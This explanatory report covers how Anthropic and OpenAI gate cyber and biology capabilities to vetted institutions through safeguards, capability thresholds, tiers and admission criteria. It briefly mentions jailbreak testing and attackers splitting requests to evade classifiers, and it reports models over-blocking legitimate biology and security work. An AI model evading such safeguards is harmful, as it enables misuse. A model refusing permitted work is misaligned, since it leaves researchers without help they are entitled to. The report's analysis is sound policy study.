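# Vetting institutions for access to restricted AI capabilities, and judging whether the risk is proportionate

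## What vetted access is and how it came about

Vetted access is access to an AI model, or to a version of one with lighter safeguards, that a developer gives only to users it has checked. Developers and researchers also call it trusted, managed or structured access. Anthropic and OpenAI built such programmes in 2026, mainly for cybersecurity and biology.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released its newest example of vetted access, a pair of models called Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model and cost the same. Anyone can buy Fable, but Mythos is available only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply and pass a check. The two differ in their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. These include refusals that the developer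 trains into the model, monitoring of accounts for misuse, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and flag or block the dangerous ones. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic relaxes them for Mythos users according to the work it has approved.

Customers would hardly notice the difference in most work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and the gap came from tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The difference is very large in the restricted fields. When Anthropic first split a model this way, in June 2026, its classifiers kept the public version from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tests, though nobody in those tests tried to get around the classifiers.

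### Why the request alone cannot settle the matter

Finding flaws in software is a dual-use capability, meaning that it can serve protective or scientific work as well as serious harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user might be a programmer who plans to fix the flaws, or a thief who has copied somebody else's code and wants to break in. A classifier that receives only those words has to give both of them the same answer, however accurate it is.

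Biology has the same problem. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the June model, on predicting how a genetic change would affect the way a virus's outer shell assembles. The virus was of a type used to carry gene therapies into the body. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models. That skill is useful to drug companies, but it could also help someone trying to design a dangerous virus.

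A developer who has only the text to judge by can therefore either answer both users or refuse both. With its public models, Anthropic mostly refuses both. It wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. In biology, Anthropic said in August that Fable would continue to block professional research and drug development queries, which left biologists with the company's less capable Opus models. For these users, the caution results in false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguards block.

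Better safeguards may not remove the need for vetting, because Anthropic's record in June suggests that safeguards are easier to make strong than precise. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to put such capabilities on general release. One week later, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release with safeguards it now considered robust enough. It said it had tuned them to be cautious and that they were stricter than would be ideal. They did not help defenders whose legitimate requests looked like attacks.

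Developers can look at more than a single message. Someone who splits an attack into many innocent-looking steps may reveal a pattern over a week of use, and Anthropic keeps records of Mythos-class traffic for 30 days partly for that reason. But by the time a pattern shows, the model has already answered some of the requests. To help the defender from the start, the developer needs facts from outside the conversation: who is asking, whom they work for, and which systems they have permission to test. Vetting is a way to get those facts. It changes the odds that a given request is honest, though the request itself remains just as ambiguous.

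The developer is trying to control uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. A would-be attacker can already get some help from a search engine, so the concern is how much the model adds. That added capability also makes the model useful to defenders.

### Between withholding a model and publishing it

Under vetted access, a developer lets selected outside institutions use a new model, either by inviting a few or by admitting applicants that pass its checks. This is less restrictive than keeping the model inside the company and more restrictive than a general release, in which any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use the model but the developer still runs it on computers it controls. The most open option is to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which lets anyone copy the model, alter it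 and remove its safeguards.

The range is a useful first guide, but it treats two decisions as one. In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) divided access into three components: which parts of a model the developer shares (weights, code, training data, outputs), what people may do with those parts (send prompts, inspect, retrain), and which groups get that permission. They warned that describing access as a single spectrum can suggest that usefulness rises evenly along it. In their terms, Fable and Mythos customers get the same part of the model, its outputs, and use it in much the same way, but the customer groups and the safeguards differ.

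How much control a developer keeps over a model depends heavily on which part the vetted group receives. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights soon leaked. A developer that keeps the weights and sells only answers can still cut everyone off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a directive from the US government. Both companies' 2026 programmes work this way, so "access" below means permission to use a model that stays with its developer or with a cloud company acting for it.

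Restricting access also has drawbacks. Kembery and colleagues listed valuable uses that nobody develops, delayed safety research, and a growing gap in power between people with access and people without it. They also noted that there was little evidence on how large the risks or benefits of different kinds of access were. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what already exists from other models and tools. Marginal risk falls as competitors catch up, which both OpenAI and Anthropic expected to happen. OpenAI wrote in February that many cyber-capable models, some with published weights, would soon be widely available. Anthropic estimated in June that other companies would take six to twelve months to match its first Mythos model. On that view, restriction gives defenders a temporary head start.

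Access should be proportionate, which means it should serve a real purpose, go no further than that purpose needs, and carry a risk that its benefit justifies. For example, a hospital group that wants to scan its own software for flaws has a real purpose, but this doesn't mean it needs a model that will write working attacks on power grids.

### Three groups with early or special access

News reports about "trusted partners" often mix up three kinds of user, all involved in Anthropic's June launch. Safety testers get access to a model so they can look for its flaws. Outside organisations attacked Fable 5's safeguards for Anthropic, and a "bug bounty" paid members of the public for successful attacks. More than 1,000 hours of that testing produced no universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one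 in a short first trial.

Vetted access, as the term is used here, mainly concerns institutions that want a restricted capability for protective or scientific work, such as the cybersecurity partners who received Mythos 5 in June. Ordinary commercial partners, by contrast, try a product before it goes on sale. The payments company Stripe, for example, tried the version of Fable 5 that everyone was about to get, and reported that it made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A developer choosing a commercial partner has to judge whether it will keep a secret until launch day, which is much easier than judging whether an institution can safely hold a tool for breaking into computers.

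The purpose of a company's access is a better guide to which group it belongs in than the company's name. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software, and customers in the programme could also use the model through their cloud services. Anthropic also named safety testers among those it wanted to add to the programme later.

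### Earlier cases, 2019 to 2024

The idea of vetted access is older than the programmes. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, and in the meantime shared the larger versions with selected research partners. The restriction in this staged release was always going to end, since each stage finished with weights that anyone could download.

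In 2022 the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access" as an alternative to publishing models. The developer would keep the model and let people use it through a controlled interface, limiting what they could do and, where necessary, who could use it. Two years later Kembery and colleagues cited the proposal as an academic idea that had already shaped research and policy.

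OpenAI's handling of Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, came closer to the present arrangement. In March 2024 OpenAI previewed it with a small group of partners, some of them in education and health care, and held back a wide release. The partners had to agree not to impersonate anyone without consent and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. The preview therefore had the main parts of vetted access, with chosen institutions, uses that OpenAI knew about, and conditions. A way for institutions to apply in large numbers came later.

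### The programmes of 2026

The main dates are these.

- 5 February: OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that ties stronger cyber capabilities to identity and trust; it later becomes part of OpenAI's Daybreak.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and gives Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations.
- April: OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model, under vetted access.
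- 2 June: Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- 27 August: Anthropic reports the first participants in an access programme for life scientists.
- September: Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program takes its present form.
- 6 October: Anthropic relaunches its Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access.
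- 9 November: Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 through both verification programmes.

Project Glasswing began by giving a closed group access to Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and calls the model a "gated research preview". Anthropic said then that it had no plan to make the model generally available. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He still thought the caution was justified, partly because of testimony from people with nothing to sell. One of them, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on Linux, said that AI-written bug reports had gone from obvious rubbish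 to real findings within about a month.

The Cyber Verification Program ran alongside Glasswing and offered less. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the earlier version of the program gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos to follow. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic merged the two programmes in October. The merged programme has three access tiers, each with its own entry requirements and set of relaxed safeguards.

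Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current tiers of access. Defense Access, the lowest, covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real, and is open to both individuals and organisations. Red Team Access is for organisations whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access, the highest, covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank payment systems, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier together with the US government. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the highest tier, and Anthropic expects most such operators to need only the lowest.

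OpenAI has a comparable arrangement in biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The company offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions that already have service agreements with it, after reviewing their governance and safety controls.

Any such review includes a know-your-customer check, in which the developer confirms a customer's identity, ownership and business before serving them. Developers borrowed this practice from banks. Anthropic, for example, asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number. But a genuine company can still employ a dishonest person or have its passwords stolen. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it or passes it on. Diversion occurs when access, or what the model produces, passes from an approved institution to someone the developer never approved. To address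 diversion, Anthropic approves an organisation only for its own security work unless the organisation gets separate permission to serve customers. A security firm can get that permission for a service in which its own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

To notice misuse after approval, a developer needs to see how customers use the model, but some customers have confidential information to protect. Some have zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no record of their prompts and answers. Anthropic requires 30 days of records by default for Mythos models. It is preparing a system that would run the safety monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible cyber customers who already have zero data retention may keep it for Mythos 5.2.

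## Deciding that a capability should go only to vetted institutions

Before a developer vets anyone, it has to decide that a model can do something too dangerous to offer every customer. OpenAI and Anthropic make this decision under policies they wrote themselves. The policies set capability thresholds, which describe in advance the model abilities that would require the company to add safeguards. Most large developers have adopted the idea. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, found such thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

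### From a test result to a restriction

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps in most detail. OpenAI first chooses which capabilities to track. A capability must be measurable by tests and plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with older tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be either immediate or irreparable. The three tracked fields are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, though the last has little to do with vetting customers.

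OpenAI then tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best supporting software available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Most tests are automated, and each has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or an outside evaluation. OpenAI treats even a thorough test as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

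If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the plausible routes from the planned release to severe harm. For each route, they choose safeguards, decide how to measure whether those work, and set the result they must reach. For example, a would-be poisoner with little training might ask the model directly, use a jailbreak, or return under a new name after a ban. Refusal training addresses the direct request but doesn't stop the person from opening a new account. Vetting is one possible way to block a route. Staff record the routes, safeguards, evidence and residual risk in a report.

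### Where OpenAI draws its lines

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. It also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI has committed to halting development until it has specified them.

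In 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet a California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. It has three tiers for cyberattacks and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tier 1 covers models that add little to what public sources offer, although in cybersecurity it also covers models that give real technical help with known methods of attack. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical levels.

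| Field | High (2025) and Tier 2 (2026) | Critical (2025) and Tier 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Compared with unlimited use of 2021 tools, the model gives meaningful help to novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and so enables them to create known threats. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US government's top class. Alternatively, when connected to equipment, it completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved. |
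| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It might automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of flaws that matter in real operations. | With tools, and with no human involved, the model finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems. Alternatively, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. |

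A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. For cybersecurity, Tier 2 also specifies that the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations.

The two documents differ much more in how they define harm. The 2026 framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The dollar figure is hundreds of times lower than in the 2025 document. But the capability descriptions hardly changed, so the lower figure alone doesn't lead OpenAI to restrict a model any earlier. No test measures how many deaths a model would contribute to, so testers have to work from phrases such as "meaningful" help and "reasonably hardened" targets, which leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached the capability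 threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule that out.

### Three arguments for a safe release

To release a High-capability model, OpenAI has to address every known and plausible route to severe harm with at least one of three claims about malicious users. An appendix to the Preparedness Framework lists evidence that might support each claim.

The robustness claim is that malicious users can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and jailbreaks fail. Testers can check this by attacking the model and recording how much effort each successful attack took. OpenAI can also count the jailbreaks found in earlier releases and pay the public to look for more.

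Under usage monitoring, the model may sometimes give harmful help, but OpenAI catches the user before the damage reaches an unacceptable scale. The evidence includes how much misuse the monitors catch, how often they raise false alarms, how quickly human reviewers act, and how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak. Testers can also see how many accounts they can open without anyone noticing.

Trust-based access is the claim that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. Vetted releases, including OpenAI's release of its life-science model GPT-Rosalind, depend on this claim. OpenAI lists measures that could support it, such as an established relationship with the customer, identity checks that make use traceable, and barriers that stop banned users from returning. OpenAI can also set different conditions for different customers, such as how many requests they may send.

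The evidence for this third claim is thin. OpenAI's list includes only one way to assess it, which is to widen access gradually and watch carefully for abuse, though the list is illustrative and OpenAI may do more. This check produces evidence only once customers have the model, whereas testers can try to get past a model's refusals before launch. A developer could also send invented applicants through its own vetting and count how many are approved. OpenAI's list doesn't include this, and the closest item is the account-opening test, which OpenAI files under monitoring.

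Monitoring for abuse also produces evidence slowly when there are few customers. If 200 institutions used a model for a year and none misused it, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 1.5% a year, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. This assumes the developer would have noticed every case. A claim that customers can be trusted therefore depends on monitoring, and it is weakest for customers whose records the developer doesn't keep.

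### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, the test results and safeguards reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose different conditions, which could include restricting the model to vetted customers.

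OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members. Leadership can also decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and by the company's account, only the board can overrule the chief executive.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it affects release. The officer is a staff member who runs the policy and reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships. The two then report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment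 only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that competitors already pose.

### How Anthropic's standard for vetted users changed

Anthropic was planning for vetted users well before it had a programme for them. Its online policy history (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan from October 2024 to judge partners on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their proposed work. Vetting would be a "compensating control" for partners who needed weaker safeguards, to make up for the protection Anthropic had removed.

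Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set formal requirements for models above its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before sharing a version with reduced safeguards, Anthropic had to set criteria for when that was appropriate and demonstrate that the replacement controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". The policy suggested combining vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans.

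That standard is demanding. Suppose a classifier stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. Removing it for approved users gives the same assurance per user only if they are a hundred times less likely than ordinary users to make such requests, or if monitoring makes up the difference. Anthropic would have needed some estimate of how much safer its approved users were.

Since it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic no longer has to show, for a particular group of users, that vetting makes up for the missing classifiers. The current policy mentions vetted users in one phrase, "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards", in a list of existing protections that Anthropic promises to maintain or improve. That promise covers the protections as a whole, so it does not preserve the old standard for each group of users, even though Anthropic also says its measures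 will stay at least as robust as before.

The policy now recommends a broader test for the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should give a strong argument that its products won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this test but does not guarantee it. It explains that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and that no company can keep the overall risk low if its competitors don't take similar care.

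The current policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks. In 2025 Anthropic had them on a watch list and said it would consider tiered access for models with advanced cyber skills. It put its capability tiers for cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California law.

### Withholding Mythos Preview, April 2026

This gap became important with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it showed signs of unusual ability early in training. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which they did from 24 February. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic concluded that general access could speed up attacks, and gave the model only to its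 Glasswing partners, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's best-known restriction was discretionary. The company stated in a footnote that the decision did not come from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had judged the catastrophic risks covered by that policy to be low, and thought that the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would stay low even if everyone could use the model.

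Anthropic deserves some credit for holding back a valuable product when its main safety policy did not require it to. But because the restriction fell outside that policy, outsiders had no published threshold for judging when it should end. Anthropic had said only that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, and in June, two months after announcing the restriction, it decided that it had built them. Its confidence in the safeguards had changed, but Mythos still had the dangerous ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that in a recent test Mythos had needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

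The biology tests on Mythos Preview show how hard it can be to apply an existing threshold. Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to use the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. None produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model could not replace rare expertise. However, the model had reached the top of many objectively scored tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was increasingly relying on subjective judgement.

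### Keeping professional biology off Fable, August 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone but restricted several kinds of work, including cybersecurity and biology. At the June launch, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities they would find nowhere else. The alternative was to withhold the model from all customers for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

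Legitimate biology can look a lot like dangerous biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic worried that skilled attackers would use this overlap to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. It pointed to a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

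On 7 August Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. The original had blocked harmful and dual-use requests, plus a wide "safety margin" of requests that were very probably harmless. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it, and narrowed the margin. In Anthropic's tests, Fable handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could now ask about laboratory results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions.

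Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that professional work, including virology and toxicology, stayed blocked. The 85% figure refers to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, so it doesn't measure any gain for professional users. The change helped students a great deal but drug designers very little.

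For the drug designer, the restriction is reasonable only if they can get the capability another way. On 7 August, that alternative had been promised but was not yet available. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it had enrolled the first participants in its life-science programme but had not opened enrolment to scientists generally, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Until a vetting programme can admit the people who need the capability, blocking professional work in effect bans most of them from using it.

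Anthropic kept its existing block on research biology even though it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the same release, it loosened its cybersecurity rules so that any customer could use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, but requests to write exploits still went to a weaker model. A developer can thus restrict a single task within a field. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign groups, and that its safeguards respond differently to each.

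### The company as its own judge

One objection is that the company judging the model also sells it. If it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it may have to delay the release or turn away customers. It can also have an incentive to overstate the danger, since a model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell attracts attention, as Willison pointed out about Mythos Preview.

The history of one Anthropic threshold shows why outsiders might worry. In April, the threshold for new biological weapons covered any model that could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help by making people more productive. It said this was not the danger it had in mind, judged Mythos Preview to be below the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording,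 which it did seven weeks later.

Under the new wording, a model has to be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as damaging as COVID-19. Anthropic therefore made one part of the threshold harder to reach and the other easier, rather than simply loosening it. It is still a problem that the same company wrote the rule, decided what it meant and then rewrote it while its own model was close to the threshold.

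The companies do sometimes decide against their immediate commercial interest. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and it blocked professional users in biology and medicine, where it sees the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. These decisions are evidence of restraint, but they are weaker evidence of how a company would handle a close call when a competitor is about to release something similar.

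Staff can provide another check because they know the systems well enough to notice a weak argument, though they depend on the company for their jobs. Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. For its report on Mythos Preview, it asked an internal stress-testing team and some outside reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate.

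Outside review would answer the objection more directly. Under Anthropic's rules, a reviewing organisation can't have a financial stake in the company, and reviewers can't have close personal ties to its staff. But the rules require a full outside review only when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out so much that the public can't assess the conclusions. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available.

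Anthropic largely accepts the objection. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work voluntarily until then. Neither company's policy currently requires an outsider to confirm that vetting makes up for the safeguards it replaces.

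## Choosing which institutions to admit first

A developer that restricts a model must decide which institutions get access first. Checking each one takes time, and defenders keep their head start only until competitors release something similar, so an organisation that waits six months may lose most of the benefit. Anthropic began in April 2026 by inviting partners it had chosen. OpenAI argued that developers should publish criteria and take applications. By the autumn, each company was using much of the other's method.

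### The invitations to Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the project's eleven outside launch partners: three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three network and security firms (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), two chip makers (NVIDIA and Broadcom), Apple, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. Together, they look after the main operating systems for phones, desktop computers and servers, and run the largest cloud services.

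Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April, so Anthropic had made its first choices before there was a public programme to join.

The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which would average about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations. After the preview, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. In return, partners would share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

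Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which work on open-source security, and $1.5 million going to the Apache Software Foundation. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source, so there was already one application route in April.

About 150 organisations from more than 15 countries joined in June. They added industries that the first group had mostly lacked, such as power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Many were vendors whose code other organisations and governments depend on. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others before the expansion. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

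The names of only some of the new members became public. 9to5Mac (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were among the new members. According to Hale (2026), the telecoms company BT was the first UK firm to publicly join Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

### What Anthropic's test measures

Anthropic said that a successful attack on the code of any of the new partners could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

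When thousands of organisations run the same software, a flaw in it endangers all of them, and its maker can protect them all with one fix. An AI developer with time to vet only 50 institutions will therefore probably protect more people by admitting the makers of widely used software than by admitting 50 of their customers.

But the test measures how bad an attack would be, and a developer also needs to know how much the model would help the institution. Apple already employs skilled people to look for flaws in its software. A small vendor whose code is just as widely used, but which has only two security staff, might gain far more from the same access.

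The figure of 100 million is also hard for an outsider to use. Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimates, or whether "affect" means a day without electricity or the theft of an email address. The figure favours companies with customers in many countries. An attack on an electricity company serving all of Portugal could kill hospital patients and still fall far short of the figure, because the country has only about ten million people. Anthropic applied the estimate to most partners rather than all, so such a company might still be admitted, but it would not know what it had to show.

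### OpenAI's case for taking applications

OpenAI used both methods from the start. In the February pilot, individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals on security work, while teams that wanted more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

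On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) against hand-picking who gets access. It did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It claimed that the risk of a cyber capability depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. If so, good evidence about a user can justify giving that user more access. OpenAI wanted this evidence to come from clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it could automate over time.

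Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

The practical part of this argument is hard to dispute. Anthropic itself said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and no company can get to know that many by invitation. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that the company had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, but the two figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI's includes customers with only the lower level of access.

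Objective checks are less useful when the developer can't admit everyone who passes. A student learning to test websites and the engineer who maintains a bank's payment system can both pass an identity check, so the developer needs some other reason to admit one before the other.

### How OpenAI became more selective

OpenAI had to choose whom to admit first when it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model, and gave it to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days later, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined OpenAI's wider programme. Eight were banks or investment firms, and five, including Cisco and CrowdStrike, were also launch partners in Glasswing. Although OpenAI's programme was open and Glasswing was by invitation, they had attracted many of the same leading companies.

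At the end of April, OpenAI announced a newer model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for "critical cyber defenders". AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised Anthropic for the same kind of restriction. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) said the company works with security vendors in particular because they can turn what a model finds into protection for their customers, for example by blocking an attack at the edge of a network before the permanent fix is ready.

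In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for tasks such as writing exploits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported a test on requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. Red answered 95% of them, Blue 2%, and the ordinary public version 1.5%. Blue may still help with everyday tasks such as analysing malicious software, but for advanced work it was hardly better than having no special access.

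The next model, Astra, was the first that OpenAI judged to have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that a small group of "alpha testers" would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by Blue customers. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name its members, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026).

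In November, OpenAI still kept the standard safeguards on Astra and several newer models for Blue users and relaxed them only for Red users. Individuals could not apply for Red, and organisations in Red needed separate approval for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also weighed an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This required a judgement about how much the applicant matters, much like the one Anthropic made for Glasswing, which is very different from an automated identity check.

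Anthropic, meanwhile, has let organisations apply for any tier of its Cyber Verification Program since October, though it offers independent researchers, maintainers and bug bounty hunters only the lowest tier. It said it would move existing Glasswing members to the highest tier, but it expects most infrastructure operators that apply now to need only the lowest. An early invitation to Glasswing could therefore have lasting value.

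Both companies were probably responding to the same pressure. A developer wants to know more about each applicant as its model gets more dangerous, because one bad user can do more harm. But refusing honest users does less to prevent harm as competitors catch up, and long waits become harder to defend.

### Ranking defenders by importance and readiness

In 2025 researchers proposed a more systematic way to set the order, called differential access. The developer distributes advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. It encourages as many defenders as possible to use low-risk capabilities. For riskier ones, it controls access and gives certain defenders priority. For the most dangerous, it refuses all but a select few, but still tries to find some defenders who can benefit.

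The developer first sets a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source code, because a vague goal leaves too many candidates. It then judges each candidate on two scales, criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much other people and organisations depend on the candidate. Maturity is how well the candidate protects itself, and whether it has the staff and systems to use the model. At a minimum, every candidate should have a record of dealing with security incidents and no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations.

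| Group | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
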